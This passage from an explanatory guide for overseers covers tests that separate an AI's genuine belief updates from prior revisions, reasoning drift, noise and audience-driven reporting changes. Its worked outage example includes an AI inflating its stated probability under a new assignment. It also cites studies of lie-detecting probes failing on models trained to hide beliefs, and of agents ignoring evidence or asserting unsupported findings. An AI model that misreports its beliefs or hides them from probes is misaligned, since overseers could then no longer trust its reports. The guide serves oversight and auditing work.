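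Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, and think that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets four standards for calling an internal pattern belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

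Newer probes are still unreliable in the cases that matter most for detecting a reporting change. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. But both probes and a detector based on token probabilities became much less accurate on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning traces, still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used those traces to verify the hidden beliefs. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

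So if a probe reads 0.46 while the AI says 0.72, the overseer has a reason to investigate whether the AI has changed how it reports its beliefs, but the gap doesn't prove that it has.

### A validation checklist

Before relying on a probe, an overseer should check the following. The first four items apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to the outage.

- **Accuracy.** Does the probe predict the AI's verdict on outages it wasn't trained on? When it reads 0.7, does the AI blame the update about 70% of the time?
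- **Coherence.** Do the readings for "the update caused the outage" and "the update did not cause the outage" add up to about 1?
- **Uniformity.** Does the probe work for other components, longer conversations and both of the AI's roles? *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar test, scoring lie-detecting probes on kinds of lie that were absent from their training.
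- **Use.** If someone alters the activations that the probe reads, do the AI's diagnosis and its advice about a rollback change accordingly? A random alteration of the same size should do much less.
- **Controls.** Does the probe fail when someone shuffles its training labels? Does it do better than a simple classifier that sees only the words of the log? If it doesn't, there is little reason to think that it reads the AI's judgment.
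- **Noise.** How much do the readings vary between rewordings of the same question? A shift has to exceed that variation to mean anything.
- **New evidence.** After a further clue, does the reading move in the same direction as the AI's answer?

A probe that fails on use may still predict what the AI will say, but it can't explain why the AI says it. A probe that fails on uniformity is unreliable for comparing the AI before and after a change of role.

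### Without access to activations

Most customers of commercial AI services can't run any of these probes, but they can answer some of the same questions from text alone. In *Reasoning Theater*, forced answers gave nearly the same results as probes. Forcing an answer requires cutting the reasoning trace short, which many services don't allow. An overseer using such a service may be able to switch reasoning off, ask for an immediate answer, and compare it with the answer after reasoning. If the AI gives 0.72 both times, the written reasoning probably contributed little.

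Changing the estimate a model is told it gave earlier can also substitute for shifting its prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (2026) describes an experiment using the records of patients who might need a ventilator. At each of 4,580 points in the records, the researchers showed a language model the same clinical evidence five times, changing only the risk estimate it had supposedly given earlier. Any systematic difference between the answers must then come from that number.

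In the outage, the overseer could change the AI's earlier answer to 0.10, 0.30 or 0.50 and leave everything else the same. If that answer is the AI's only record of what it knew before the log, a likelihood ratio of 2 should move it to 0.18, 0.46 or 0.67. But if all the earlier evidence is still in the context, the old answer adds no information, and the final answer should be the same in all three cases. An AI that still gives 0.18, 0.46 and 0.67 is deferring to its earlier answer when it should be reading the evidence again.

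## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

After running the tests, the overseer has to decide why the AI changed its stated belief and what to do about it. The cause determines what to check. If the log raised the AI's stated belief from 0.30 to 0.72, someone should find out whether the log is genuine and came from the right server. If the AI raised its prior for faulty updates, confirming the log helps little, and someone should compare the new prior with the incident history.

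Whether the belief changed because of new evidence or a revised model also determines how many other answers need checking. A log about last night bears on one outage, but a higher prior affects every outage the AI diagnoses, so one bad revision can distort dozens of answers. A revision also makes the AI's track record a weaker guide. If causes the AI rated about 70% likely have turned out right about 70% of the time, that is a good reason to trust a new estimate of 72% reached in the usual way, but a poor reason to trust one that depends on a prior the AI adopted yesterday.

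The distinction also matters for accountability. Someone who wants the release team to take the blame could forge a log or persuade the AI to interpret the genuine log differently, and fact-checking would catch only the forgery.

### Forecasting and research

When an AI and a professional forecaster disagree, the disagreement alone is now weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using another benchmark. Asking an expert is therefore a weaker check on an AI's forecast than it used to be, and how the AI got its number matters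 more.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether evidence drove an AI's change in belief. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as unsupported changes in probability, picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

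The timing of changes is more useful. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same 230 events on several past dates, using only news from before each date. With search tools, the models' average Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.670 in the first third of each event's forecast dates to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, the score stayed flat. The forecasts improved most at the steps where the models recorded the most new evidence, as expected if evidence drives the changes. A large change in a forecast on a day with little news therefore deserves a closer look.

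The distinction matters more for research agents because they carry beliefs from one experiment to the next. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, re-examined AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for results that surprise a language model. The original version asked the model about each hypothesis without showing it earlier findings. When the researchers showed it the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking, the number of surprising results fell by about 37%. An overseer can make the same mistake by using an outdated reference model. If an AI has learned properly from ten experiments, its next answer will look like a revision when compared with the prior it held before the first.

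### Reading the tests together

Each cause tends to leave its own pattern across the tests:

| Test | New evidence | Model revision | Further reasoning | Reporting change | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Relevant new facts | Often a new role or instruction | No new facts, more working | Often a new audience or answer format | Nothing relevant |
| Residual | Within the noise floor | Above the floor, but small under the AI's new assumptions | Above the floor | Above the floor | Usually within the floor |
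| Series | Movement matches the gain in certainty | The AI's rule changes at some date | Drift when no evidence arrives | Shifts that follow the audience | Movement with no gain in certainty |
| Separate variation | The change needs the log | The change needs the assignment or another trigger | The change needs time to reason | The change needs the assignment | The change comes and goes between identical runs |
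| Related questions | Answers about this outage change | Answers about other outages may change too | Answers about this outage change | No matching change | No consistent pattern |
| Trace | Relies on a new fact | Uses a new base rate or likelihood | Corrects an earlier step | Defers to someone, or gives no reason | Different reasons each time |
| Probe | Moves with the answer | Moves with the answer | Moves during the reasoning | Stays near its old value | Scatters |

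A model revision and a reporting change can look alike in the first four rows. Once the overseer knows that the assignment caused the residual, the related questions are the quickest way to tell them apart.

When the tests disagree about what an answer depends on, an experiment that changes the evidence should outweigh a reading of the trace. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that, for any trace and answer, two AIs could produce exactly that trace and answer from the actual data but respond differently if the data changed. Someone who examines only the original run from each can't tell the AIs apart.

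They also gave AI agents 18 questions about biological datasets, then ran the agents again after removing or reversing the evidence for the right answer. Claude agents answered 95% correctly on the original data, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and responsive to the two edits. In one trace, an overseer would read the agent's honest remark that the gene in question was missing from the dataset, then see it name that gene anyway, without depending on the evidence.

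The overseer still needs the arithmetic, preferably with likelihoods from the incident history, because an experiment doesn't show how far the AI *should* have moved. If nobody has validated a probe in both of the AI's roles, the answers to related questions should outweigh it. If the rerun conversation no longer produces an answer near 0.72, the branches may be measuring a different change, and the overseer has to rely on the records and the arithmetic.

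### A verdict on the outage

Suppose the overseer runs every test on the move from 0.30 to 0.72.

The records show that a log and a new assignment arrived between the answers. The wording of the question, the AI's version and its settings stayed the same. The company had scheduled the review of the release team a month before the outage, so the assignment is not evidence about the cause.

The log has a likelihood ratio of 2, which predicts an answer of 0.46. The residual is a factor of 3, well above the noise floor of 1.7. In 20 earlier outages, the AI's residuals averaged close to zero, so it doesn't usually ignore its priors or count logs twice.

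The overseer then runs four branches five times each, asking each time for the probability of a faulty update and, separately, for the chance that a rollback would restore the service. The AI has said that chance is 90% if the update is to blame and 10% if it isn't, so a rollback answer of r implies a probability of (r − 0.1)/0.8 that the update is to blame.

| Branch | Stated probability | Rollback answer | Credence it implies |
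|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Log only | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Assignment only | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.605 | 0.63 |

The log doubles the odds with or without the assignment, so the AI hasn't changed how it reads the log. The assignment doubles the odds implied by the rollback answers, as if the AI had raised its prior from 0.30 to 0.46. In both branches with the assignment, the AI also states odds about 1.5 times the odds its rollback answers imply. Together, these factors account for the whole sixfold change (2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6).

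The trace contains no correction of an earlier step, and the AI stays at 0.46 when given extra time to reason without the assignment. Together, these results rule out further reasoning as a sizeable cause. The provider's probe reads 0.60 when the AI states 0.72. This fits the rollback answers, but nobody has tested the probe on the AI as a reviewer, so the overseer doesn't use it to set the shares.

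In log odds, the verdict is:

| Cause | Share of the change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence from the log | 39% | 34 to 44% |
| Model revision (a higher prior) | 39% | 25 to 50% |
| Reporting change | 23% | 10 to 35% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The range for the log allows for noise in the averages of five runs. The other two ranges are wider because the boundary between them depends on the rollback figures. If the AI really thinks a rollback has an 85% chance of working after a faulty update, rather than 90%, the reporting share drops to 14% and the revision's share rises to 47%.

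The overseer can now correct the 0.72. Removing the reporting change lowers it to 0.63. Updates caused 30% of outages in the incident history, and the AI has offered no reason to depart from that rate, so the overseer also rejects the higher prior, which lowers the figure to 0.46. A rollback then has a 47% chance of working, which may make it worth trying, but the company has no basis yet for blaming the release team.

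### Responding to each cause

When new evidence explains a change, the overseer should verify that evidence by checking whether the log came from the right server, whether the clock was correct, and who chose this log from the others. If the log passes these checks, the overseer can accept the answer and doesn't need to recheck diagnoses of other outages.

If the log later turns out to be wrong, the AI should give up what the log contributed and keep the rest. Language models have trouble keeping the rest. In one task from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, ten open-weight models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when this changed the right choice, but only 46.7% of the time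 when the chosen candidate also had the highest score and so was still the right choice. Brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped less.

Without the log, the AI in the outage example should return to 0.30, or to 0.46 if the company has accepted the higher prior. An AI that falls to 0.05 has treated the loss of support as evidence against the update.

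A model revision needs a decision. The overseer writes the new assumption as a plain claim, such as "faulty updates cause 46% of our outages", and someone who knows the subject approves or rejects it. The overseer then asks the AI again about everything that depended on the assumption. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, suggest a way to find those conclusions. For each one, ask whether it would still hold if the assumption failed and everything else stayed the same:

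- If it would fail and has no other support, withdraw it.
- If it would become doubtful, mark it as uncertain.
- If something else supports it well enough, keep it.
- If a planned action relies on a withdrawn conclusion, stop the action and plan again.

This is much easier if the AI recorded its reasons at the time. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that check items such as software libraries before publishing them. If a security key turns out to be invalid, everything that relies on it fails, but the warning mentions only the key. Agents that remembered only plain facts still published 62% of the items with a fault of this kind further up the chain. When the memory also recorded what each approval depended on, this rate was 0.3%. Discarding every stored approval after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks. When the agents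 learned about the dependencies in a different session from the approval, their records were less complete, and they published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the faulty items. An overseer with incomplete records may therefore do better to recheck everything.

If further reasoning explains the change, someone should repeat the derivation, using a program where possible. If the result is correct, they should record it with the date so that nobody later counts it as a second piece of evidence.

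The overseer should disregard a reporting change and use the belief that the AI's other answers imply. The overseer should also note who or what prompted the change, since the same pressure may have affected answers that nobody tested.

When a change in the stated belief is noise, the overseer should collect more runs instead of looking for an explanation. With a standard deviation of 0.14 in log odds, averaging four answers halves the spread to 0.07. The overseer should record that average rather than pick the run with the most convincing trace.

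### When to welcome a model revision

An overseer who rejected every revision would worsen another common failure, which is not revising beliefs when the evidence calls for it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by research agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of traces, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Those models are old now, and a language model labelled the traces, but newer work suggests the same problem. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of a small Gemini model on two discovery benchmarks. In about a quarter of the failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis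 but kept its belief anyway.

A revision is welcome when the old assumptions have predicted badly. Suppose updates caused six of the company's last eight outages. If the true rate were 30%, updates would cause six or more of eight outages only about 1% of the time, so an AI that raises its prior and cites these outages has a good reason. The overseer should also check that the AI makes the same revision in both roles and can name an observation that would count against the new assumption.

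The company can make its approval provisional. The AI gives one forecast under each prior for the next ten outages, and the company compares the forecasts with the confirmed causes. The comparison may need more than ten outages, because if updates cause five of the ten, the result favours a rate of 46% over one of 30% by only about 2.3 to 1.

Some research systems already include this kind of review. *EvoSCM* (2026) has an agent maintain several competing causal models and test each revised model against all the evidence so far. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry that keeps a permanent log of every hypothesis. An agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. The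 log also shows whether the agent invented a hypothesis, refined an old one or merged several.

The registry controls changes to a probability better than it controls its starting value. The agent sets its own priors, which averaged 0.35 for entirely new hypotheses and 0.81 for merged ones. A merged hypothesis can therefore start above the threshold for support. Higher priors may be reasonable for ideas that build on tested ones, but an overseer should review them when they enter the registry. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up below 0.5, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough.

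### When the expensive tests are worth running

Running four branches and a trace analysis on every changed answer is impractical, but a quick screen, such as the residual, can pick out the changes that deserve more work. *TRACE* (2026) uses a similar process for agents' memories, in which a broad scan flags statements that may be out of date and a stricter check confirms which ones are.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes contain a material revision, meaning one that would alter a decision. The screen catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 15% of the other changes:

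| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material revision | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No material revision | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flagged changes (37%) contain a material revision, so a flag is a reason to test further rather than a verdict. Of the 785 unflagged changes, 20 (2.5%) contain one.

Whether to run the expensive tests depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that a change contains a material revision, d the share of such revisions that the expensive tests detect, L the loss from missing one, and C the cost of the tests. On average, the tests save p × d × L, so they are worth running when

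p × d × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(d × L)

Suppose the tests cost $200 and detect 90% of material revisions. If missing one costs $1,000, the threshold for p is 0.22. The overseer should test the flagged changes and leave the rest. If missing one costs $10,000, the threshold drops to 0.022, and even the unflagged changes are worth testing. With a screen that costs $5 per change, the totals for 1,000 changes are:

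| Policy | Total cost if L is $1,000 | Total cost if L is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Screen everything, test what it flags | $76,000 | $328,000 |
| Test everything, without a screen | $210,000 | $300,000 |

With these figures, the expensive tests aren't worth running if L is below about $600. Between $600 and about $8,700, the overseer should test only flagged changes, and above that it should test every change. L depends on how many answers an assumption affects, which is another reason to find that number out. If an AI misreads one log and the mistake costs $500 once, the tests cost more than they save. If it adopts a bad prior that costs $500 at each of the next 20 outages, L is $10,000.

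The rule leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting a sound change. If the expensive tests do that with probability f, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of K, the overseer should add (1 − p) × f × K to C.

The value of p also depends on the circumstances. If 40% of the changes that follow a new assignment contain a material revision, a flag raises the probability to 78%, not 37%. The overseer can estimate such rates by running the expensive tests on a random sample of changes, including some that the screen didn't flag. The sample has to be fairly large because, with the figures above, 50 unflagged changes would contain no material revision about a quarter of the time. Finding none would therefore not show that the screen catches every material revision.
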